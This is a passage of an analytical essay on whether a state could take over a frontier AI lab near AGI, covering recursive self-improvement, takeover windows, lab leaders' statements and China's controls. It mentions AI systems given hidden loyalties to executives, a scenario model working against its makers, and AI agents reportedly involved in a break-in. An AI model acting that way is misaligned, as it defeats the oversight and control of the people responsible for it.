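Some skills may also require experience outside the data centre. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research would not by itself produce superintelligence across all domains, because a system gets good at solving problems only through slow contact with the environment where they arise. He warns readers that he makes "bombastic claims", often flippantly. If he is right, a lab would have to deploy its systems widely to make them good at diplomacy or manufacturing, which would give officials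 a better chance of noticing. Officials would be less likely to notice a lab's systems getting good at hacking, since the lab can create realistic software to attack and defend on its own computers.

### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements of how much of their research they have automated. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

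These figures show that AI does a growing share of the work, but a lab can automate a lot of work without starting a self-sustaining feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to find out when such a loop would start. It concludes that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

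Suppose, for illustration, that 1% better models raise a lab's research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes the next models 1.2% better. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.6, so an initial 1% improvement in the models leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the total never exceeds 2.5%. If 1% better models raised research output by 0.9% instead, the product would be 1.08, and each improvement would be slightly larger than the last.

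Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Their paper is dated 15 September, seven weeks before METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025.

METR's finding is consistent with the estimate. A lab that gives its researchers a much better tool may double its speed once and then get no faster. The loop sustains itself only if the AI's contributions keep increasing the lab's speed, and a single comparison between two periods can't show whether they do.

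Ramez Naam finds that AI copes less well with messy real research than benchmarks suggest. If AI takes over the tidy tasks and leaves the messy ones to people, those people will set the pace of the whole process. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, this bottleneck would lower one of the elasticities in the loop, and the loop could then sustain itself only if the others were large enough to compensate.

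On balance, the evidence from 2026 supports a substantial speed-up of AI research. It doesn't yet support a forecast that a lab will go from automated research to superintelligence within months. Such a rapid transition can't be ruled out, though, because the feedback loops are strengthening and much of the best evidence is inside the companies.

### How long the window might last

To reach decisive capability after AGI, a lab has to build AI that is far better than people at the relevant tasks, then turn that superiority into power that officials cannot overcome. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion cover only the time needed for the first step, which Aschenbrenner mostly puts at about a year. His Situational Awareness treats superintelligence as decisive in itself, so it adds little time for the second.

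The ranges below combine the estimates for automated research with the time the lab might need to turn its advantage into power. They are judgements, because nobody has measured either.

| Window | Length | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Four to six months | The research loop sustains itself with existing chips, and superiority in hacking or political strategy is enough to hold off the state |
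| Middle | One to three years | Experiments slow the research, and the lab needs time to gain allies, money or equipment |
| Long | More than five years, perhaps never | The loop fades, power requires new factories and wide deployment, or rivals and the state keep pace |

The middle range seems the most plausible. The short window would require several uncertain things to all turn out in the lab's favour, while the long one assumes that very capable AI still could not overcome the bottlenecks that slow people down.

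These lengths are measured from when AI research is automated. If AGI is defined more broadly, as AI that matches professionals in all office work, much of the window may have passed before *A*.

### Why a takeover might fail

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It argues that people who seized states in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The paper identifies three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally, they could build hidden loyalties into systems that others use, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

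A head of state or the head of a lab could exploit all three. The paper analyses risks in advance, so it cannot show how likely they are. But its argument about human cooperation applies to a lab resisting a government takeover as well as to coups, and resisting is easier because the lab doesn't have to govern a country.

*Superiority in cyber operations* would probably come first. Officials plan, communicate and pay people through computers. If a lab's systems were far better than the government's at both attack and defence, officials could no longer be sure that their plans were secret or their equipment reliable. The lab might not need to use this advantage, since officials who knew about it might decide against a confrontation. OpenAI already classes Astra's hacking ability as critical. For now, the government can use such models too, as the National Security Agency reportedly did with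 Mythos.

*Political influence* could protect a lab without any hostile act. A company with very capable AI could give its lawyers and lobbyists better advice than government staff receive, and it might be popular if its systems had found cures for diseases. Many voters might also own part of it. Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Once pension funds hold the shares, a president who threatens the company also puts people's savings at risk.

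*Economic dependence* on the lab would grow as firms and government departments replaced staff with its systems. A department that had dismissed half its clerks could not quickly go back to working without AI. It could switch supplier if competitors offered equally good systems, and its dependence would then give the lab little protection against a takeover. Without such competitors, a takeover that interrupted the service could stop benefit payments or hospital bookings.

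Copies of the model and computing power abroad would limit what the government gained by taking over the company. Labs have customers in many countries and can rent computing power in several, so another government might have legal authority over some of the systems. A copy of a model takes up little storage, but running millions of automated researchers requires a very large data centre. The US could press an ally to close such a centre, but the ally might refuse, and the US would then control the company without having sole control of its AI.

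*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, addresses whether a small group with better technology can defeat a much larger power. One participant cites Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered a large American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others reply that these conquests owed much to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that an AGI would find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. The example suggests that a small group can win if its opponent is already divided. A lab's prospects would similarly depend on whether Congress, the courts and the president were united against it.

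### Why a takeover might succeed

Everything a frontier lab needs today is within reach of the police and the courts. Its data centres are large buildings that use as much electricity as a city, the police can find its managers, and its banks obey court orders. It also depends on chip makers and cloud companies that have no reason to break the law for a customer. A lab that refused an order would need all of these to keep operating, so officials might only have to cut off one.

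A lab may be most vulnerable through its funding. In early 2026, jhallard described labs that were far from profitable and had committed to buying billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, assuming that investors would keep funding them. In his scenario, the threat of government involvement alone scares investors into cutting off the company's funding. A lab that sold the work of AGI could earn enough to stop depending on investors, but it would still need banks to hold and move its money.

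The government tested part of its power in June 2026, when an export-control order required Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 from everyone who was not a US citizen. Cowen, an economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, writes in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that the only practical way to comply was to take the model down altogether. According to the company's announcement, the order also covered Mythos 5 and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use. Anthropic obeyed, which is good evidence about the balance of power in 2026 but little evidence of what a lab with much stronger AI and less to lose would do.

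Participants in the 2014 discussion considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that became far more productive. One argued that the team would only have to overcome the world's armies, not outproduce the whole world. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, replied that even after a thousandfold increase the team would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were much more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

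However, labs have grown much larger since 2014. A lab with a budget of $50 billion starts fifty times larger than the team in the discussion, so it would need a correspondingly smaller productivity gain.

Christiano made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump. If AI research capacity suddenly became the world's most important resource, he wrote, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He said he would be surprised if the world were still completely unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. In December 2026 governments had made some preparations, but no agency was publicly known to have a plan for taking over a lab, which makes his case for the state weaker than it looked in 2014.

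A lab's employees might side with the state in a takeover. To refuse a lawful order, the lab's head would need guards, engineers and lawyers willing to risk prison for a company that most of them joined for the work or the pay. Some would also think that elected officials have a better claim to command AGI than their employer does. KatjaGrace similarly argues that the United States might have used its early monopoly on the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but that any small group inside the project would have found that hard, because the weapon took a large organisation to make and use.

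A lab that broke with Washington would also lose Washington's protection. Bostrom expected powerful states to steal, buy or destroy promising projects in other countries. The lab would have to hold off China as well as its own government, without an army or diplomats to help.

### Staff knowledge and the Cowen–Curran exchange

Seizing a lab would be of limited use if officials couldn't run it afterwards. In *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a Marginal Revolution post about the Fable 5 order, Tyler Cowen writes that the US government cannot nationalise the labs "and then proceed to run them effectively". He also lists other limits on its power over them. The government needs the companies to stay in business and their share sales to go reasonably well. It wants to use access to models as an instrument of power abroad, and it has to stay ahead of China. It can only issue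 restrictions it can enforce, which rules out limiting a model to US citizens. Chinese and open models will continue to improve in the meantime.

Most of these points concern the drawbacks of a takeover, which a government that feared for its own authority would probably accept. The claim about running the labs is more serious because, if true, the takeover would fail to achieve its purpose, but Cowen doesn't argue for it in the post.

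jhallard does. He describes training as a process with no reliable recipe. Unremarkable decisions sometimes produce excellent models for reasons nobody understands, and the knowledge of a few researchers can separate a leading lab from a mediocre one. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and by early 2026 had still not caught up with the leaders. Many of the most important researchers are also already rich, so a government could not easily pay them to stay.

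OpenAI's staff demonstrated this leverage in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back in his job within five days. Officials who replaced a lab's managers today could likewise have the legal authority to do so but lose the staff they need.

Andrew Curran, who comments on AI developments, replies to Cowen that automated researchers would let a government run a seized lab without its staff. If the lab has AGI, he must be largely right, since AGI can by definition do nearly all of the researchers' intellectual work. Cowen's claim is most convincing before the lab has AGI.

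But automated researchers would help the government only if they worked for it. If the old managers had built a hidden loyalty into the systems, the government might own the company but still receive advice that served someone else. Even with loyal systems, officials would have to choose goals, judge results they didn't understand, and notice when something had gone wrong. They would want help with that from some of the former staff or from experts at a rival lab.

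Automation also changes whose agreement a lab needs to refuse a government order. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee automated research. Governments can replace executives, sue them or hold them personally liable, so jhallard thinks the state may do best to wait until automation has made the researchers unnecessary, which he calls "nationalization by patience". However, automation would also help a lab's head who wanted to refuse an order, because he would have to persuade only 15 people instead of 200, and researchers whose work no longer matters can't stop the company by resigning.

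Waiting therefore helps the state only while it can still get command of the systems. The best window for a takeover opens when AI can do most of the staff's work and closes when the lab has decisive capability. If that window lasts two years, a patient government could prepare and then act. If it lasts four months, even a takeover by contract with a cooperative lab would come too late, because it might take six months to reach working control.

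### A lab three months past AGI

A lab might automate its AI research in December and face a takeover the following March. Suppose its automated researchers supply a hundred times as much labour as its former staff did. If labour and experiments matter equally to progress, the lab would make 30 months of ordinary progress in those three months. If experiments matter twice as much as labour, it would make about 14 months of progress.

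The leading lab's closest rival was four months behind in December and has not yet automated its own research. In March the leading lab is therefore 15 to 31 months ahead, measured at the ordinary pace of progress. That lead is probably enough to make its systems much better at hacking than anything the government can get elsewhere.

If the president and Congress agree on a takeover, the lab probably couldn't stop them. It still rents its data centres, depends on American banks and has no factories. Hundreds of its employees know roughly what it has built. Government departments use its older public models but could manage without them. The exception would be a lab whose research loop was strong enough to produce decisive capability within three months, which is faster than even the short window.

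Running the lab would be harder than seizing it. The automated researchers could keep working if the government had the passwords and could trust the researchers. Officials would be sensible to pause and check the systems for hidden loyalties, but the rival will automate its own research in April and could overtake the seized lab if officials shut it down for six months. A government that wanted command of AGI would therefore need control over both companies.

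### A lab three years past AGI

The government moves against another lab three years after AGI. The same arithmetic would give this lab the equivalent of 14 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but no simple formula is reliable over such a range. The length of the delay therefore no longer settles the outcome, which depends more on what rivals and the government did during those three years.

Suppose first that four companies automated their research within a few months of one another. The armed forces bought systems from all of them, and federal auditors who understand the technology have worked inside each company since the first year. The largest lab is rich and popular, and taking it over would cause a bitter political fight. But the state can protect its networks with a competitor's AI, move its own work to another supplier, and put experienced people in charge of the lab on the first day.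 The lab therefore doesn't have decisive capability, even though it is far past AGI.

Suppose one lab kept its best systems for internal use and got far ahead of everyone else. It owns power stations and robot factories, some of them abroad, and its software runs most federal departments. A dozen executives command the automated workforce, and the lab has few other employees who could side with the government. Officials can still send agents to its headquarters, but they prepared their plan on the lab's software, with advice from its systems, and they have no comparable AI to check either. If the executives refuse, the takeover will probably fail. If they agree, officials will have no way to tell whether the systems now obey them or still obey the executives.

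## Whether a lab would bring the government in voluntarily

A lab's leaders could also ask for a takeover. They would probably know before any official did that their systems were approaching decisive capability, and they could invite the government in while it could still compel them. With their consent, the government might gain working control by contract in about six months, whereas Congress could take years to pass a law forcing an unwilling lab to comply. The takeover forecast could therefore come true even if officials recognise the stakes late, as long as the lab's leaders want a takeover.

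### The choices open to a leading lab

A lab that expects to reach decisive capability first has at least seven options, and it can combine several of them.

| Choice | Main reason for it | Main reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the government and ask for direction | State protection from foreign spies, and help if the lab fears losing control of its systems | The lab may lose command for good, to an administration its staff distrust |
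| Offer access by contract | Revenue and goodwill, while the lab keeps the final say | Officials may demand uses that the lab has ruled out |
| Disclose publicly and restrict release | Less misuse, and a warning that reaches more than one administration | Lost sales, and rivals learn what is possible |
| Pause | Time to make the systems safe | Rivals catch up |
| Seek an international arrangement | The same limits bind everyone | Slow to negotiate and hard to verify |
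| Say nothing | Rivals learn nothing, and officials have no reason to step in | Employees may leak, and the lab has to face foreign spies alone |
| Use the capability itself | Power, or a belief that nobody else would use it as well | Probably illegal, and staff might refuse to take part |

A lab has practical reasons to want the government's help. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about Chinese espionage, and officials can speed up permits for power stations or keep chips away from foreign competitors. The government can also make it legal for labs to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support", probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

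A lab that fears losing control of its systems wants the government's help to slow down, but distrust of the administration is a reason not to bring it in. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". If the lab gave him command, he might order its researchers to go faster. Lab leaders who want caution could reasonably prefer a law, which would also bind the president, to putting him in charge.

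Employees' views matter because lab leaders still need their staff. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their labs' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees would probably support a pause or outside supervision, but they might not want the Pentagon to run the lab.

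### What lab leaders have said

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A government project could qualify. But the charter has no clause about handing AGI to a government if OpenAI builds it. It does commit the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

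Around the start of March 2026, Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reports, though he added that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". He was answering questions on X about OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon, and didn't offer to give up OpenAI's own project.

In the same session, a developer asked whether OpenAI's government contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access if it built AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said no. "We control which models we deploy," she replied, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. She was speaking about the present, and a later contract could have different terms. But her answer is more useful than Altman's remark for predicting what OpenAI would do, because it describes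 how the company understands its obligations. OpenAI could sell the Pentagon one model and keep a much better one for itself without breaking its contract.

By June OpenAI was asking Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models, according to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its position in November gave the government a smaller role. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with labs required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that if superintelligence meant people losing control of their future, OpenAI would prefer not to build it at all. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on agreement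 between companies and gives governments no specific role. The plan also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the limits.

Altman seems to see the danger of a company with too much power. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* cites a September post in which he said AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in one person or company. That month he also told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), "We do not want to be the only company." A lab leader who believes this has a reason to share control of AGI, but Washington is only one option. He could also share it with other companies, the public or several governments.

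Dario Amodei has made more specific offers. In his September essay, he committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists with lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei conceded that, although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

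On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and rules that tie the pace of development to progress on safety. The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and officials could block training or use if capabilities passed set limits without matching safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wanted more than voluntary promises because a single company could endanger the public by abandoning them.

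Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support an international pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI. None of these leaders has asked a government to take command of his lab. Amodei comes closest, with a proposed law that would let officials stop a training run but not decide what the lab trains instead.

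### Restricted releases, pauses and equity talks

The labs have already made some sacrifices. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first and offered to work with federal officials on the model's hacking abilities, even though it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities. It also let officials examine the model before release. Altman called this voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

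Both companies told officials about a dangerous ability and gave up sales, which is evidence against the fear that a lab would say nothing. But a restricted release leaves the strongest system with its developer. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If labs did this without giving officials access, the public would be safer from misuse, but the government would know less about what the labs had built.

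Pauses are better evidence that a lab will give up part of its lead. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying this came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. If the closest rival is four months behind, six weeks is about a third of the lead.

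Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Yet both companies kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno notes, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

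These pauses show that the companies will give up some time, but not that they will give up control. A six-week delay in reaching AGI would help officials who are nearly ready, but it covers only about a quarter of the six months that even a cooperative takeover might need.

The embedded evaluators could help more, since they might notice automated research months before it appeared in a report to officials, but that depends on their access. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says they are not getting the full employee-like access the labs promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. In a lab that had automated its research, the most valuable secrets would be the methods it used, so the evaluators could lose access to the information officials most needed.

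In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in the leading labs and make Americans partners in the AI revolution. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund and would donate shares to it, while Anthropic stayed out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

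OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5% government stake. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that such a small stake could be political insurance for a lab. It might cost the lab less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up, and it would let the company say that the public shares in its success. Kalash also warns that owning part of a lab may make a government less willing to investigate it. A 5% stake would give the government no power over training, so a lab that offers one may be trying to make a takeover less likely.

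### Refusals, late disclosures and doubts about motive

The clearest evidence that a lab might not bring the government in voluntarily is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. A lab that would rather lose government business than accept such terms for an existing model would probably not hand over AGI without conditions. But the dispute was about particular uses, and Anthropic might accept a government arrangement that kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons or put them into law.

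OpenAI took the deal that Anthropic had turned down, but this may be weak evidence that it would accept a takeover. Altman admitted that the agreement was "definitely rushed" and said he wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought that Altman didn't want the government to nationalize AI companies and that an agreement might reduce the pressure to do so. If Newton is right, giving the government access by contract can be a substitute for a takeover as well as a step towards one.

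Labs have also disclosed some incidents only after outsiders found them, as with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI didn't yet know of its agents' part in the break-in, so this is weak evidence of concealment, but it means that even a willing lab may fail to warn officials. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did know and still took at least ten days to tell the Australian government. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a lab can satisfy the law with one document and follow another in practice.

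Critics doubt the motives behind the calls for caution. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can afford compliance costs that small firms can't. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who believes that Amodei really wants to keep going at full speed. Anthropic was also about to go public when Amodei published his September essay. A reputation for caution could have appealed to customers, though a delay to its next model is unlikely to impress investors.

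The offers can be worth something even if the motives behind them are selfish. If Congress passed a law that let officials block training runs, the officials would have that power whether Amodei had asked for it out of concern or to burden his competitors. Motives matter more for promises that no law enforces, because Anthropic could drop those as soon as they stopped being useful to it.

### Why a lab might change its mind

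A lab's conduct now doesn't reliably predict what it would do with decisive capability. Today it needs the government's protection, permits and tolerance. A lab with decisive capability would, by definition, no longer need the government's tolerance, and it might not need the protection or permits either.

Whether a lab prefers government supervision also depends on its chance of winning the race. For illustration, suppose its leaders rate their own command of AGI at 10, a government-supervised arrangement at 6 and a rival's command at 0. If they have a 40% chance of winning, going alone is worth 4 on average, so they prefer supervision. If their chance rises to 80%, going alone is worth 8, and they prefer to keep the government out. Their preference switches at 60%, although their ratings of the three outcomes stay the same.

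Therefore, when a lab's leaders publicly support regulation, that doesn't show whether they would share power after winning the race. Leaders who sincerely want public control would support regulation now, but so would ambitious ones who are afraid of losing. The state is most likely to get the labs' consent while several are close together and none is confident of winning. It would also have to make the agreement binding, because a promise that the winner can withdraw doesn't protect the losers.

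Automated research would also leave fewer employees whose agreement the leaders need to keep the government out. But Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because automated research and the Hugging Face incident made the danger more concrete to him, and leaders with a much stronger and less predictable system might be frightened enough to ask the government for help. They might also not know that they had decisive capability, since no test measures whether a company could defeat its government. If they underestimated their power, they would keep acting as if they needed the state.

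### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a leading lab that keeps the government informed. Early in 2027 the lab, a fictional company called OpenBrain, shows its new model, Agent-2, to national security officials. OpenBrain wants good relations with the executive branch because almost no other body could still stop it, and because the executive branch would probably find out anyway. Chinese spies then steal the model. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team, but decides against nationalization because it fears slowing the work. In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that a later model is working against its makers, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the lab.

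The scenario is a reasoned story, and its events are not evidence that a real lab would behave this way. It depends on many steps happening in order. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%. Progress in 2025 was also slower than forecast in the scenario.

AI 2027's account of the lab's motives is more useful because it can be compared with real conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about their most capable models in 2026, and the Fable 5 episode suggests that the government can hear of a problem from a third party. Both facts fit OpenBrain's reasoning. Unlike OpenBrain, which is clearly ahead of its American rivals, the real labs are close competitors, and they have publicly asked for rules.

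Even in the story, the government doesn't gain control just by being kept informed. Officials know about Agent-2 months before they get a formal say in the company's decisions, which they get only after a leak. OpenBrain's openness brings *R* forward, but the government makes little use of the extra time.

### Entry on the lab's terms, and Bostrom's corporate alternative

An arrangement that a lab enters voluntarily still counts as a state takeover if it gives the government the final say, no matter who proposed it. One test is who prevails in the first serious disagreement. The lab has kept the final say if it can cancel the contract, withhold its next model or dismiss the evaluators. The government has taken over if officials can overrule the lab's managers on training and internal use, and the lab can't withdraw.

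By this test, everything the labs had given the government by early December 2026 was soft control. Amodei's proposed law would go further, since officials could prohibit a training run against the lab's wishes, but they still couldn't order a different one or take charge of existing systems. Anthropic's draft bill from October, which would bar any agency except the Commerce Department from ordering suspensions, shows how a lab can shape the terms of government control.

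In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that the government give up the option of taking over AGI development. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. In his example, a single foreign country might own up to 20%, and different classes of shares would carry different numbers of votes. The host government would regulate the company and could block unsafe products, require staff vetting and stop work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it, and the company would make expropriation as difficult as possible, partly by placing data centres in several countries.

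Bostrom argues that laws protecting property may be more reliable than a new institution created for AGI, and that rivals who own shares in the leading company have less reason to fear it or race against it. He also thinks the model would be fairer to the rest of the world. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of humanity, shared a nationalized project equally and nobody else had a stake, the Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is complete inequality) would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The comparison probably overstates how fair his model would be, because founders and early investors own much more of an AI lab than the average shareholder owns of the stock market.

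The model could be set up quickly because it needs few new institutions. Bostrom says the present system already roughly resembles it, and he considers it especially attractive if AGI is near. The government would need testers and enforceable rules, but it wouldn't have to learn to run a lab.

His safeguards against expropriation would also weaken the state's position in a crisis. Data centres abroad that protect the company from a greedy government would still protect it if it stopped obeying safety law. The host's veto works only while the company can't defy it, so regulators would still have to act before *D*. The promise not to nationalize might not last, since a later Congress could repeal it if the stakes frightened legislators enough.

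Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" and recommends it only tentatively. Parts of it are coming about without a plan. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its new shareholders would lose money if a government seized the company without paying full price. The public stakes Trump has talked about also fit the model, as long as they stay small, but he has not promised the labs that they won't be nationalized, and the rest of the model depends on that promise.

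## Whether China's government would act sooner

Most of the delays described so far come from American institutions, especially Congress and the courts. China's government faces fewer such obstacles and could probably take control of a lab soon after deciding to. But there is little public evidence that its leaders expect AGI soon, so they might not make that decision any earlier than the US government.

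### How Beijing directs private AI firms

China's best-known AI developers include the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach to such companies as "state steering". Officials have at least six ways to shape what a company does without owning it.

| Means | How it works | What it shortens |
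|---|---|---|
| Party channels | Party organisations inside companies, and officials in contact with founders, pass on the leadership's priorities | The time for a decision to reach the lab |
| Model registration | A company needs official clearance before it offers a model to the public | The legal steps to stop a release |
| Data and security reviews | Regulators examine how a company handles data and protects its systems | The legal steps to inspect a lab |
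| Procurement | State bodies and state-owned companies choose whose AI to buy | The time needed to win a lab's cooperation |
| Allocation of computing power | The state builds and leases computing clusters, and influences which chips companies buy | The time needed to slow or redirect training |
| Administrative guidance | Officials tell a company what they expect without passing a rule | Almost the whole legal stage |

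Registration has already delayed an important product. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but didn't open it to the public for months, while the internet regulator finished its generative AI rules and approved the model. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 on whether China is racing to build AGI, notes that approval takes some companies several months. But the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab that automated its own research might therefore have nothing to register, much as an American lab might have nothing to report.

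Government guidance can restrict a company's supply of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that when the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. But the companies found other supplies, buying more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits and renting better chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Beijing could order a company to stop using rented chips, but it couldn't reassign those chips to another lab.

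China's government can move quickly against a private firm, as it did with the payments company Ant Group. On 24 October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Reorganising the company took more than two years, and Ma did not agree to give up control until January 2023.

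A takeover of an AI lab would probably follow the same pattern. The legal part of *L* could take from two weeks to three and a half years in the United States, but perhaps only days in China, where no court is likely to block the party leadership. Beijing has a smaller advantage in building an organisation that can direct the work. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory train their own models, so the government has some experienced people to send. These people would still have to learn how a leading lab works, and the lab's staff would have to cooperate.

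### Whether China's leaders expect AGI soon

Being able to command a lab within days doesn't help a government much if it doesn't understand why it should. Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders treat AI mainly as an industrial technology.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan's best-known targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese academic Gong Ke points out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the document never mentions AGI. He concludes that officials put more weight on spreading AI through the economy, not that they fail to see AGI's importance.

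China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* considers this wording cautious, because it implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one approach. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, used the same term in 2023, and ChinaTalk notes that a later article in the party newspaper explained it as AI that can do several tasks. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a contested concept.

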